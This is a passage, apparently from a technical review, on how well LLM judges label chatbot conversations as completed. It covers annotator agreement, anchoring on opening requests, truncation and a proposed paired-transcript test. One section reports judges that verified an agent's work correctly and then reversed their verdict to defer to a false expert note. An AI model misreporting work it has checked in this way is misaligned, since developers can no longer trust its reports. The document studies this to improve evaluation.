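| Completed | 60 of 78 (77%) | 79 of 83 (95%) |
| Partially completed | 20 of 87 (23%) | 15 of 92 (16%) |
| Not completed | 55 of 93 (59%) | 13 of 98 (13%) |

When the judge labeled a conversation "completed", both annotators usually agreed with it. Its "partially completed" label was the least reliable of the three for annotator 1 and almost the least reliable for annotator 2, and both considered most of those conversations completed. The "not completed" label matters most to a developer looking for failures. Out of 100 conversations with that label, annotator 1 would confirm about 59 as failures and annotator 2 about 13.

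The check also covers only WildChat, although the study's main results are about Bing Copilot, whose users ask for different things. The judge may match human annotators more or less often on Bing Copilot conversations.

### Conversations with nothing to complete

In 51 of the annotators' 97 disagreements, annotator 1 labeled the conversation not completed and annotator 2 labeled it completed. Hicke and Tomlinson found that most of these conversations had no concrete task, such as "Hi". Annotator 1 could reason that the chatbot accomplished nothing, and annotator 2 that it did everything the user asked.

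The judge mostly agreed with annotator 1 on these conversations, which is consistent with Hicke and Tomlinson's conclusion that the judge's failure label mainly identified vague conversations.

Their tables support this conclusion. If we merge "partially completed" with "completed", the labels record only whether the chatbot made substantive progress. The judge's kappa with annotator 1 then rises from 0.29 to 0.49, while its kappa with annotator 2 hardly changes, from 0.12 to 0.13, and the annotators' kappa with each other stays at 0.25. On this question, the judge agrees with annotator 1 much more than annotator 2 does, as we would expect if the judge and annotator 1 treat conversations without a task the same way. The kappa of 0.49 is therefore weak evidence that the judge can recognize a task that went wrong.

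A separate label for conversations with no concrete goal would remove much of the disagreement. Without those 51 conversations, the annotators' agreement would be 77%, with a kappa of 0.47. This estimate is optimistic, since removing disagreements always raises kappa and some of the 51 conversations did contain a task. Of the 46 disagreements that would remain, 37 are between "partially completed" and "completed". To resolve those, the annotators would need a rule for when an almost finished task, such as the letter with the wrong title in the job conversation, counts as completed.

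### Estimating agreement across the whole collection

The figures of 52% and 39% describe a sample in which each of the judge's labels is equally common. To estimate agreement across all of WildChat, Hicke and Tomlinson weighted each label by how often the judge uses it:

estimated agreement = Σ (share of conversations with the label × agreement on that label)

The results were 72% for annotator 1 and 81% for annotator 2. Hicke and Tomlinson don't publish the shares, but these two results imply them. The judge must have labeled about 82.5% of conversations completed, 5% partially completed and 12.5% not completed, give or take about three points because of rounding. The calculation is then:

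annotator 1: 0.825 × 0.77 + 0.05 × 0.23 + 0.125 × 0.59 = 0.72

annotator 2: 0.825 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.16 + 0.125 × 0.13 = 0.81

Weighting reverses which annotator agrees more often with the judge. This is because annotator 2 rejected almost all of the judge's "not completed" labels, which are rare in the full collection, and accepted almost all of its "completed" labels, which are common.

The higher percentages overstate how good the judge is. With the same weights, annotator 1 would label about 70% of all conversations completed and annotator 2 about 92%. A program that labeled every conversation completed would therefore agree with annotator 1 almost as often as the judge does, and with annotator 2 more often (92% against 81%). The judge's weighted kappas are about 0.30 and 0.18, close to the original values. A developer can use the weighted percentages to estimate how often a typical label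 is right, but they are little help in assessing whether the judge can find failures.

### Expert reviewers of a workplace chatbot

Agreement was higher for AIDA, Amazon's chatbot for employees. Piskala and colleagues compared human experts' labels with those from the three-model vote, which used models available by 2025, such as Claude Sonnet and GPT-4. The experts and the models followed the same written standards.

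In about 75% of conversations, the experts agreed with the models on where each goal began, whether each reply succeeded and why any failure happened. They disputed a goal boundary or the quality of a reply in 13% of conversations, and the cause of a failure in 17%. These add up to more than 25%, so some conversations had both kinds of dispute. The 75% figure is stricter than a figure for success labels alone, because a conversation counts as a disagreement even if the experts dispute only the cause of a failure.

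If the 13% covers all disputes about boundaries and replies, then the experts and the models agreed on both in 87% of conversations. That is impressive for inferred goals, but the paper doesn't report a kappa or how many conversations the experts checked. We can roughly estimate kappa by treating the 87% as agreement on whether goals succeeded. About 78% of AIDA's goals succeeded. If the experts and the models each labeled goals successful at that rate, they would agree 66% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.62.

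Piskala and colleagues attribute the disagreements to unclear guidance in the written standards. They expect to bring disagreement below 5% by using the experts' corrections to improve the prompts. They should measure the improvement on new conversations, since the revised prompts may work better only on the cases the experts corrected. They also acknowledge that their method may miss fluent but false answers, and an expert who doesn't look up the answer would miss them too.

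AIDA's users gave negative feedback on 2.65% of conversations with several turns, compared with 0.9% of those with one turn. The labels show a similar pattern, with a lower success rate for goals that took several turns. This is only weak support for the labels, because few users give feedback and the every-turn rule counts against longer goals anyway.

### Conversations with a written goal

Chuang and colleagues made an easier comparison at PayPal, because each simulated conversation came with a written goal and the correct final state. Their judge was a 2025 version of GPT-5 set to medium reasoning effort. Two experts labeled 50 conversations, and the paper reports that the experts and the judge all agreed on 82.7% for goal completion and 94.7% for each of two checks on whether the simulation had invented information.

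According to the abstract, agreement between people and the judge "exceeds 90%". This may refer to the average of the three figures, which is 90.7%, but the figure for goal completion alone is lower.

The 82.7% is also puzzling, because agreement on 41 of 50 conversations would be 82% and on 42 would be 84%. The researchers may have counted pairs of labels instead. Each conversation has three labels and therefore three pairs to compare, which makes 150 pairs, and 124 of 150 is 82.7%. The other two figures also fit, since 142 of 150 is 94.7%.

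If that is how they calculated it, full agreement was less common than the paper reports. When three people choose between two labels, at least one pair always agrees. A conversation with full agreement adds three matching pairs and any other conversation adds one, so if *a* is the number of conversations with full agreement:

3a + (50 − a) = 124

This gives a = 37, or 74% of the conversations. The paper doesn't explain its calculation, so 74% is only a possibility, but the published figure may not be comparable with those from other studies.

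Chuang and colleagues also had three annotators judge whether the model had correctly inferred the state of the account after each of 50 tool calls. Their kappa was 0.86, and the majority considered the inferred state correct 92% of the time. People agree much more easily on whether a balance should now be $650 than on whether a chatbot completed a task.

Detailed criteria can produce even higher agreement. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests agents that carry out phone tasks according to the user's preferences. A model judge and human annotators decide whether the agent met each item on a written list, and these decisions determine whether the task succeeded. On 100 attempts, the judge and the annotators agreed on 95.7% of the items (kappa 0.89) and 97% of the final success labels (kappa 0.94). A second model judge agreed with the first on 96.4% of success labels.

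A written goal doesn't remove all uncertainty, though. *DialFork* used Qwen3.6-35B, a 2026 model, to check whether assistants had followed the steps of a procedure. The model's agreement with people was within the range of people's agreement with each other, but that range was wide. On one question, the 95% confidence interval for agreement between annotators ran from 0.28 to 0.86 on the AC1 scale. If the true value is near the bottom of that interval, matching human agreement is only a modest achievement.

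### When the judge is more generous than people

A judge can rank assistants in roughly the right order and still score them too high. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) compared a baseline assistant that used only the conversation history with two versions of an assistant that kept an explicit list of the user's possible goals. One version compared the goals in pairs to find the most likely one, and the other simply asked a model to choose.

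The users were simulations with written profiles, such as a marketing manager with a nut allergy who wants to bake a cake. Participants recruited online and GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model, scored the conversations with the same instructions and could see the user's profile. These are the average scores out of 100:

| Task and assistant | People | GPT-4.1-mini | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot, baseline | 66.5 | 84.6 | +18.1 |
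| Household robot, goals compared in pairs | 87.2 | 89.1 | +1.9 |
| Household robot, goal chosen by prompt | 88.6 | 86.9 | −1.7 |
| Grocery shopping, baseline | 68.6 | 76.9 | +8.4 |
| Grocery shopping, goals compared in pairs | 75.8 | 79.4 | +3.7 |
| Grocery shopping, goal chosen by prompt | 72.4 | 79.9 | +7.5 |

The judge overrated the baseline most, which people considered the worst assistant in both tasks. For the household robot, people scored the best assistant 22 points above the baseline, but the judge's highest and lowest scores were less than 5 points apart. A developer who relied on the judge would still see that the baseline was worse but would greatly underestimate the gap.

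These scores measure quality rather than success, but a judge that scores higher than people do would also inflate a success rate. If the pass mark were 75, all six of the judge's averages would pass, but only three of the people's averages would.

When Ma and colleagues had the model judge and people score the results instead of the conversations, the judge scored the grocery baskets 7 to 11 points higher than people did. For the robot's actions, it scored one assistant 12 points higher and the other two about 14 points lower. Subtracting a fixed number of points therefore wouldn't correct the judge's scores.

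Ma and colleagues emphasize the high correlation between the judge's scores and people's, 0.99 for grocery baskets and 0.85 for robot actions. Both figures can be reproduced from three averages, one for each assistant, so they are very uncertain. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the judge scores too generously. A judge that gave every assistant exactly 20 points more than people did would still have a correlation of 1.

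### Why agreement varies so much

A written goal probably explains part of the difference between 39% and 97% agreement, because the judge and the annotator don't have to guess what the user wanted. But the studies also differ in subject, judge model and type of label, and none had people label the same conversations with and without the goal. Knowing the goal also doesn't ensure accurate labels, since Advani's judges had trouble detecting false claims of success even with the full task specification.

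The range of possible requests also matters. AIDA mostly answers employees' questions about topics such as leave and expenses, so Amazon can write down what a good answer looks like. WildChat users might want a poem, a translation or a casual conversation, and no set of standards could cover all of these in the same detail. AIDA's result shows that fairly high agreement is possible with inferred goals, at least when the product is narrow and everyone follows the same rules.

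Agreement also depends on how many labels there are and how much they overlap. In *NC-Bench* (2026), a test of conversational skills, a person and two model judges, Mistral-Large and Llama-3.3-70B, classified 60 replies by what the assistant did, such as repeating or paraphrasing an earlier answer. The judges' kappas with the person were 0.75 and 0.82. When the researchers reduced the labels to pass or fail, both kappas rose to about 0.90, because many disagreements were between labels that led to the same result.

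*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, also found higher agreement with fewer labels. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model. On responses that two annotators had labeled the same way, it matched them 44.9% of the time with four labels for what happened to the disputed claim, and 85.2% of the time when the labels covered only whether the model had kept or dropped the claim.

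Merging labels helps when people confuse similar ones. It wouldn't have solved the problem in WildChat, where most disagreements were between the two extremes, "completed" and "not completed". Merging "partially completed" with "completed" left the annotators' kappa at 0.25, and merging it with "not completed" raised kappa only to 0.26.

Disagreement between annotators also limits how well any judge can score. If two annotators agree on 62% of conversations, a judge can match both of them on those but only one of them on the other 38%. Its average agreement with the two can't be higher than:

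(0.62 × 2 + 0.38 × 1) / 2 = 81%

GPT-4o-mini averaged about 46% on the WildChat sample. The annotators' disagreement doesn't fully explain this poor result, since a better judge could have scored much higher. But no judge could have reached the 97% from iPrefBench, because no set of labels would have matched both annotators.

A judge also tends to do better on the cases that people find easy. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each turn of the conversations, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. The more the annotators agreed with each other, the more often the judge agreed with them. When all five agreed, the judge matched them 93% of the time with two possible labels and 63% of the time on a rating scale. A developer who checks a judge only on clear cases will therefore overestimate how well it does on the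 rest.

### When more than one label is reasonable

Comparing a judge with annotators usually assumes that each conversation has one correct label. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine what happens when a conversation has several. They distinguish forced choice, where the annotator picks one label, from response sets, where the annotator marks every reasonable label.

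Suppose 100 people label a conversation in which the user writes only "Hi", and 60 choose "completed" and 40 "not completed". There are at least two ways this could happen:

- 60 people think that only "completed" is right, and 40 think that only "not completed" is right.
- All 100 think that both labels are reasonable, but 60 lean toward "completed" when they have to pick one.

In the first case, 60 people would say that a judge that answers "not completed" is wrong, while in the second nobody would. A forced choice produces the same data in both cases, so it can't show which one is true.

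Guerdan and colleagues express this as an equation:

O = F × E × θ

Here θ is the share of people who would accept each set of labels if they considered the question carefully. E describes the mistakes they make through inattention, and F describes how they pick one label from the set they accept. The researcher sees only O, the share who choose each label. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if nobody makes mistakes, a researcher can recover θ from O only if every set that people might accept has its own answer. A yes-or-no question, for example, needs a "maybe" for people who would accept either answer. In completion labeling, "no concrete goal" would serve as that extra answer for many conversations.

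The model assumes that everyone picks from the set in the same way. The two WildChat annotators apparently didn't, since one leaned toward "completed" for conversations without a task and the other toward "not completed". A majority vote with a third annotator would therefore mostly reflect that person's habit.

In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that a single forced-choice rating differed from the whole rater population's decision on 30% of items. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tested. Clearer answer options helped almost as much. One rating per item with a separate "maybe" option worked as well as three without it.

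Guerdan and colleagues then compared five older models as judges on real online comments that people had rated for toxicity: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small and Mistral Large. The raters had chosen between "very toxic", "toxic" and a single option that covered both non-toxic comments and comments that were hard to judge. The researchers had to assume how many of those who chose the combined option would also have accepted "toxic".

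When they assumed 30%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the judge that agreed best with the majority label, made the same decision as people on 55% of comments, while the best judge by that measure did so on 84%. Choosing a judge by its agreement with the majority label would therefore have given a result 34% worse than the best available. When they assumed 20% or less, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best choice by both measures. A developer can't tell which case applies without asking people which labels they would accept.

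For conversation labels, annotators could mark every label they would defend, and the developer could count the judge as correct if it chose any of them. The judge would then not be marked wrong for choosing one of several defensible labels for a conversation like "Hi". But the test would be too easy if annotators marked two or three labels for most conversations, so the developer should report how often they marked more than one. If they did so often, the label definitions probably need rewriting.

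### Disagreement about the goal and disagreement about the outcome

A judge and an annotator can give different labels because they inferred different goals, or because they inferred the same goal but disagree about whether the assistant met it. These problems need different solutions. In the job conversation, they might disagree about whether the user wanted the senior analyst post, or agree on that but disagree about whether a letter with the wrong job title counts as finished.

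A judge and an annotator can also agree on a label after inferring different goals. By the end of turn 6, the user had both a letter for the senior post and a suitable role with its own letter, so the label would be the same whichever of these they took to be the goal.

As in *DialFork*, the judge and the annotators didn't have to infer the user's goal in *iPrefBench* or in the tests by Chuang and colleagues, so these tests mostly measure disagreement about the outcome.

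Piskala and colleagues came closer to separating the two by having the models label goal boundaries and the success of replies in separate fields. However, the 13% figure combines disputes about both, and the models never write out what the goals are.

In the WildChat check, GPT-4o-mini wrote a one-sentence summary of the user's task, but the published comparison covers only the completion labels. The "Hi" conversations are probably disagreements about whether there was a goal at all. For most of the other disagreements, the tables can't show whether the judge misunderstood the user or was too strict about the result.

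Earlier Microsoft research suggests that identifying the general kind of goal is easier than judging completion. Hicke and Tomlinson adapted their prompts for intent and subject from work by Wan and colleagues, who found that GPT-4's labels agreed with the human consensus with kappas of 0.57 for intent and 0.70 for subject. These are much higher than the 0.29 and 0.12 for completion. The comparison is uneven, though, because GPT-4 was a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, and a consensus is usually easier to match than one person's label. The intent labels are also broad, so a judge can recognize that a user wants text written without knowing what the text is for.

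A developer can separate the two kinds of disagreement by adding a step to the check:

1. The annotator reads the transcript, writes down the user's goal and labels the outcome, without seeing the judge's answers.
2. The annotator then sees the judge's goal, decides whether it is a reasonable reading of the transcript, and labels the outcome again as if that goal were correct.

Suppose the judge and the annotator disagree on 30 of 100 conversations in the first step. In the second step, 18 of those disagreements disappear, but 5 new ones appear in conversations where the labels had matched only by luck. The 18 arose because the judge and the annotator were working from different goals, so the judge needs better instructions for inferring goals. The 12 that remain and the 5 new ones are about the outcome, so the developer should look at the rule for success or the evidence given to the judge.

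The second step isn't blind, so seeing the judge's goal may sway the annotator toward it. Having a different person do the second step would reduce this problem, but then some of the changes would come from differences between the two people.

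## Errors that appear in long transcripts

A judge can infer the wrong goal by treating the user's first message as the goal and measuring the rest of the conversation against it. This error, anchoring on the opening request, matters most in long conversations, where the user has more chances to change their mind.

### Anchoring on the opening request

The job conversation opens with a request for a letter for a senior analyst post. A judge that anchors on this request can make the same two errors as a success rule that checks only the opening request. It can record a false success because the assistant delivered the senior letter in turn 1, or a false failure because it decides that the assistant drifted from the senior post.

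On the full transcript, the reasoning behind the false success happens to give the right label, because the user did end up with a suitable role and a letter. If the user had left after turn 3, the same reasoning would give the wrong label, because they would have only a letter for a job they couldn't get and a list of roles in the wrong city.

A judge can label failed conversations as successes and successful ones as failures, and these errors can cancel out in the success rate. If it makes eight errors of each kind in 100 conversations, the success rate is correct even though 16 labels are wrong.

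Sometimes the prompt causes the anchoring. *Asking Forever* (2026), a study of what makes assistants prolong conversations, uses a judge to decide whether the assistant has fully answered the original request. The prompt tells the judge to ignore any requirements the user adds later. That may suit a study of unnecessarily long conversations, but if a developer reused the prompt to measure success, this instruction would cause the errors described above.

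No published study appears to isolate this error in judges whose prompts don't ask for it. Doing so would require transcripts that differ only in whether and when the user changes the goal. Two studies show that position in a conversation affects how a model reads it, though neither involved a user who changed their mind. GPT-4o took more goals from the start of Sharfuddin and Breaux's interviews when it read them whole. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests models that check spoken conversations for unsafe content. It reports that detection depended on which turn contained the problem, and it describes the effect as "practically large".

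### How assistants handle a change of goal

There is much more evidence about assistants, which have to follow the user's goal during the conversation. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) summarizes 2025 experiments by Laban and colleagues. When users gave information gradually, assistants made early assumptions and "locked in" to them, so their final answers missed what the user wanted.

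*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) extended this to users who change the goal. It spread each problem, such as a school math question, over a conversation in which the user could add a detail, revise one or switch to a related task. Every conversation ended at the original problem, so the original answer key still worked. GPT 5.5 solved 99% of the math problems when it got them in one message and 80.5% after six changes.

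They also asked GPT 5.1 to state the user's current goal at the end of each turn, which is close to what a judge does. A separate model checked the answers:

| Type of change | Correct after one change | Correct after two changes |
|---|---|---|
| The user adds a detail | 99% | 98% |
| The user revises a detail | 98% | 96% |
| The user switches to another task | 89% | 82% |

The job conversation switches twice, from the letter to the search for roles and back to a letter. A judge might do better than 82% here because it can use later messages in the finished transcript to interpret earlier ones. It might also do worse, because Tack and colleagues introduced each switch with a phrase such as "Now let's think about this", whereas the job seeker only mentions having one year's experience.

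Long conversations are also harder for reasons unrelated to changes of goal, so Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, separated the two. They presented the same 125 tasks in three ways:

| How the user gives the task | Average score |
|---|---|
| In one message | 0.778 |
| In the first message, followed by turns confirming that nothing has changed | 0.734 |
| Through a conversation of the same length, with revised and withdrawn requests | 0.469 |

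The extra turns account for only about a seventh of the total loss. The rest comes from having to work out which requests still apply. Anchoring on the opening request would explain this, because the model did well when the first message contained the final goal, but so would any other confusion between old and new requests.

If a user changes goals and both the assistant and the judge stick to the old one, the judge will mistake the assistant's error for good work. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) has 315 customer service tasks in which the customer moves through a fixed list of goals, such as checking transactions and then disputing one. In new airline tasks, GPT-4o acknowledged 92.2% of goal changes without handing the customer to a person, compared with 48.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini often continued with the old plan for several turns.

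### Earlier scores, earlier verdicts and false hints

Three studies from 2026 show that judges can be swayed by information that should make no difference. They are easy to mistake for evidence about opening requests, but they tested other things:

| Study | What the researchers added | Largest or average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on prior scores | A random low score from an earlier review | Up to 0.71 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5 |
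| Accumulated messages | 5 to 50 earlier verdicts, mostly "yes" or mostly "no" | About 5 percentage points on average |
| Confirmation bias | A false note about whether the work succeeded | Up to 40% of correct verdicts overturned |

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tests how an earlier score affects a model's grading. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts, including summaries and code reviews. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave it an attempt number and a random earlier score below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points, while Llama 3.1 8B barely changed. On company data with human labels, a wrong earlier label stopped the judge from correcting 48% of errors and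 turned about 10% of its correct decisions into wrong ones.

This matters for any judge that labels a transcript turn by turn in a single answer, as in the method of Piskala and colleagues, because its earlier labels remain in its context. It has little bearing on opening requests, because the scores were random and should have been ignored, while an opening request is real evidence of what the user wants and deserves some weight.

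*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested how judging many items in one session, which saves money, affects a model's verdicts. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether code was ready for use or a meal was healthy. They saw each item either alone or after earlier verdicts, 90% of which were the same. Seeing earlier verdicts changed the share of "no" answers by about five percentage points on average. The effect was about twice as large for items on which the model was already uncertain, and it was the same after 5 earlier verdicts as after 50.

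The direction of the effect is less clear than its size. Temkit describes a pull toward the earlier verdicts, but under the paper's formula, the negative average score would mean a shift away from them. Either way, the effect depends on what the model has already answered, not on what a user asked for. It made no difference where in the session the one-sided verdicts appeared, whereas we would expect position to matter if the first message had extra influence.

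*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest effect. Its judges could run code and query databases to check whether an agent had finished its task. The researchers recorded each judge's majority verdict over three runs, then repeated the runs with a note saying that a domain expert had reached the opposite conclusion. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved correctly but still marked the task as failed.

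Brown and colleagues compared the judges' behavior with and without the note. In 67% to 75% of the harmful changes by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. The judges reversed about one in ten correct verdicts even when the note's writer admitted to having "only skimmed" the work.

The 40% figure doesn't carry over to opening requests, because these notes concerned the verdict and an opening request concerns the goal. However, a note in the middle of the agent's record had roughly half as much influence as one in the judge's instructions or in a final message. Copying the opening request into the instructions as "the user's goal" may therefore make it a stronger anchor, though the study didn't test this.

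Length doesn't make every bias worse. Temkit found no growth in bias between 5 and 50 turns. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical conversations, judges' preference for their own answers did not vary consistently with length between two and eight turns. Developers should therefore look for the feature that causes an error, such as a change of goal, as well as comparing short and long transcripts.

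### Problems that involve several turns

A judge can infer the right goal and still miss a failure because every reply looks fine by itself. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one test conversation, the customer asks what is in the cart, which contains milk, then mentions a dairy allergy and tells the assistant to confirm the order anyway. A polite confirmation looks like a good reply unless the judge connects the allergy to the milk in the cart.

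One study compared an automated release check with a thorough human review of the same conversations. In one batch, the human review found nine recurring problems, and the automated system caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects, and the release check caught none. The round numbers suggest the first batch was part of this larger one. If so, the automated system must have caught the two problems through something other than the release check, such as the judge's log of low scores.

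Zhang, Wang and Lei rate how well the system catches different kinds of problem:

| Problem | What the judge must compare | How often the system catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented statistic | Nothing outside the reply | Sometimes |
| Reply in the wrong language | Nothing outside the reply | Sometimes |
| Wrong total price | The reply and the cart data | Rarely |
| Item in the cart that nobody ordered | Several turns | Rarely |
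| Order placed without clear confirmation | Several turns | Very rarely |
| "Confirm my order" applied to the wrong order | The whole conversation | Almost never |

The judge's difficulty following a conversation explains only part of the result. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes described a problem with the cart or the confirmation step. The judge had only three categories to score: the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice, and personalization. It filed 113 of the 114 notes under tone of voice.

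The scores then had no effect, because the release check didn't use them. The check failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, didn't answer or broke one of a few fixed rules. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, it failed 121, all because the assistant hadn't responded.

However, many of the judge's 125 notes may be wrong. In a separate sample of 80 conversations, two annotators who hadn't seen the judge's output found defects in 15 and 9 conversations, with 8 in common. Together they found defects in 16 conversations, or 20%, while the judge wrote notes on 57% of its set. Unless the samples were very different or the annotators missed most of the defects, many of the notes must have been false alarms. Connecting the notes directly to the release check could therefore block many good versions.

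Human annotators also miss these problems. In seven of their eight disagreements, one annotator had overlooked a real defect. The test conversations contained unusually many difficult situations, such as cancellations and complicated diets, so the system would probably catch a larger share of defects in ordinary conversations.

The judge's form needs a place to record failures that involve several turns. A field for "an action that conflicts with something the user said earlier" would cover the dairy allergy case, and the rule for labeling a conversation successful has to take that field into account.

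### Goals that overlap

In another of the coffee conversations, the customer asks for the total for a flat white, asks how much caffeine it contains and whether it is stronger than a latte, and then says "just confirm my order". The order takes up turns 1 and 4, and the caffeine questions take up turns 2 and 3. A judge that divides the transcript into unbroken stretches, as in the method of Piskala and colleagues, therefore can't put the whole order in one stretch without including the caffeine questions.

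If the judge treats turn 4 as a separate goal and reads it alone, it can't identify which drink or price the customer is confirming. If the assistant quoted one price in turn 1 and charged another in turn 4, the judge could label both parts of the conversation successful.

The same limitation can make the judge record failures that didn't happen. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a dentist appointment, and the assistant asks for their insurance number. While looking for it, the user asks when the dentist opens. The assistant answers, and once the user gives the number, it makes the booking. The assistant has met both of the user's goals. But if the judge can only label unbroken stretches of the transcript, it may count an unfinished booking, an answered question and a finished booking, and report a success rate of 67% instead of 100%.

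Requiring each goal to occupy one unbroken stretch of turns excludes most of the possible arrangements. Six turns can be divided into unbroken stretches in 32 ways, but they can be grouped in 203 ways if turns that share a goal don't have to be adjacent. Neither count includes arrangements in which one turn serves two goals.

A developer can avoid the restriction by having the judge number the goals and list one or more goal numbers for each turn. In the dentist conversation, the turns would be labeled 1, 2, 1. This gives the judge more ways to make mistakes, so the developer should compare its goal numbers with an annotator's before using them.

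### Messages that lose their middle

The cut that Hicke and Tomlinson made to long messages removes more as messages get longer. For a message of *L* characters, where *L* is more than 5,000, the share removed is:

share removed = 1 − 5,000 / L

An 8,000-character message loses 38% of its text, and a 20,000-character message loses 75%. In the judge's input, a short marker replaces the missing text, showing that something was removed but not what it said.

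Truncating a long transcript interferes more with judging whether the assistant met the user's goal than with inferring the goal. If a user asks for a report with eight sections, the opening request is short and stays intact, but the report may be long enough to lose sections three to six. The label then depends on a guess about whether the assistant wrote them.

The cut could also distort comparisons over time. Requests to write or edit text rose from 6.1% to 11.6% of tasks on Bing Copilot during the study. If those requests produce longer replies, the judge received fewer complete conversations late in the study than early on. Hicke and Tomlinson don't report how the cut affects their labels. A developer can measure the effect by labeling a few hundred long conversations with and without the cut.

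Sending the full text can also fail, because every model has a limit on how much it can read. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that some inputs exceeded the limit and the judge gave no valid verdict, and it counts these cases as errors. A success rate should count such conversations as unknown, because they are the longest and may be the ones that went worst.

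### Finding one flawed reply

A verdict is more useful if the judge can also identify the reply that caused it. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu et al., 2026) tests this with pairs of conversations about the same source document. One conversation in each pair has a single flaw, in one reply. For example, the assistant contradicts something it said earlier or forgets an instruction from the start of the conversation. The judge gets credit only if it correctly identifies the worse conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw, from seven options.

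The 21 judges varied enormously. Tang and colleagues rated judges and pairs on the same scale, where a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of being right on a given pair. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating, 1959, and gpt-oss-20b the lowest, 762. On a pair that Gemini would get right 99% of the time, gpt-oss-20b would get it right only about 9% of the time:

odds ratio = 10^((1959 − 762) / 400) ≈ 980

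Weaker judges tended to give the same explanation for different flaws. The weakest judges overused "evasion" (talking around the question) by 42 percentage points and underused "unnecessary refusal" by about 18 points and "no clarification" by about 15. A developer who trusted these explanations would try to make the assistant more direct when it should have asked a question first.

Tang and colleagues studied Claude Opus 4.7's mistakes and wrote four new prompts to address them, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. None made Opus 4.7 as accurate as the older Claude Opus 4.6 was with the ordinary prompt. They conclude that developers would do better to change the judge than to keep adjusting the prompt.

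In *RankJudge*, the judge knows that one of two conversations is flawed and can compare them, while a judge labeling a real transcript for success sees only one conversation, which may contain no flaw or several. When Tang and colleagues had the judges score conversations one at a time, the ranking of the judges was similar to the one from paired comparisons but not the same (a correlation of 0.81). A flawed reply also doesn't always prevent the user from getting what they wanted, as the wrong job title in turn 5 shows.

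The ranking of judges also depended on which model wrote the conversations. GPT-5.5 ranked second when it wrote the conversations itself, but fell to seventh when Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them, while Opus rose from eleventh to third. Developers who create test transcripts should therefore use a different model from the one they are testing.

### A test with paired transcripts

A developer can measure anchoring on the opening request directly, with transcripts that are identical except for when the user changes the goal. The design below borrows the equal-length comparison from Zhang, Cao and colleagues and the repeated runs from Brown and colleagues:

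1. **Write an eight-turn conversation.** In turn 1, the user asks for help with a cover letter for a senior post but wants to settle the details first. Turns 2 to 7 cover details that would suit any letter, such as its length and tone.
2. **Add the change of goal.** In turn 2, 4 or 7, the user adds "Actually, I'm going for the junior post instead." The other two of these turns get a harmless sentence of about the same length. In a fourth version, all three turns get harmless sentences, so the goal never changes.
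3. **Keep the assistant's replies the same.** The assistant answers each added sentence with "Noted", so that its replies don't reveal which version the judge is reading.
4. **Write two endings.** In turn 8, the assistant delivers either the senior letter or the junior letter. The senior letter is right only if the goal never changed.
5. **Run the judge.** It labels every version three times, each time in a new session, and the majority label counts. It also writes down the goal.
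6. **Count the errors.** The developer compares each version with the one in which the goal never changed.

With 50 different conversations, this makes 400 transcripts and 1,200 judgments. The results might look like these invented ones:

| When the goal changes | Right letter labeled a failure | Wrong letter labeled a success |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Turn 2 | 4 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
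| Turn 4 | 5 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Turn 7 | 9 of 50 | 14 of 50 |

The top row shows the judge's error rate when there is no change. The increase in the rows below it is the effect of the change. Here the judge makes more errors in both directions when the change comes late.

The developer should also check how many individual verdicts changed. Suppose that with the wrong letter, the judge was wrong about 12 conversations only when the goal changed in turn 7, about one only when it never changed, and about two in both versions. If the change made no difference, each of the 13 conversations with different results would be equally likely to fall on either side. The probability of a split at least this uneven would be:

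2 × (13 + 1) / 2¹³ = 0.3%

So chance is an unlikely explanation, but the judge may have missed one sentence near the end rather than anchored on the first message. To tell these apart, the developer can add a greeting at the start, so that the senior post first comes up in turn 2. If the errors become less common, the judge probably gives extra weight to the first message. The developer can also check the goal the judge wrote down. If it wrote "get a letter for the senior post", it inferred the wrong goal. If it wrote "junior post" but still marked the senior letter as a success, it misread the outcome.

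These conversations are simpler than real ones because the user announces the change. After a judge passes this version, the developer can replace the announcement with a hint, such as the job seeker's remark about experience. The developer can also use the tasks from Rana and colleagues, since each one lists the customer's goals in order.

### Restating the goal after each turn

The most obvious remedy is to have a model update a statement of the user's goal after every turn. This has partly worked in tests on assistants. When Tack and colleagues gave GPT 5.5 the full current goal at every turn, its accuracy on database questions with task switches rose from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the whole question came in one message.

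Zhang, Cao and colleagues compared several ways of helping a model keep up with changes. These are average scores on the same 125 tasks:

| Help for the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.367 |
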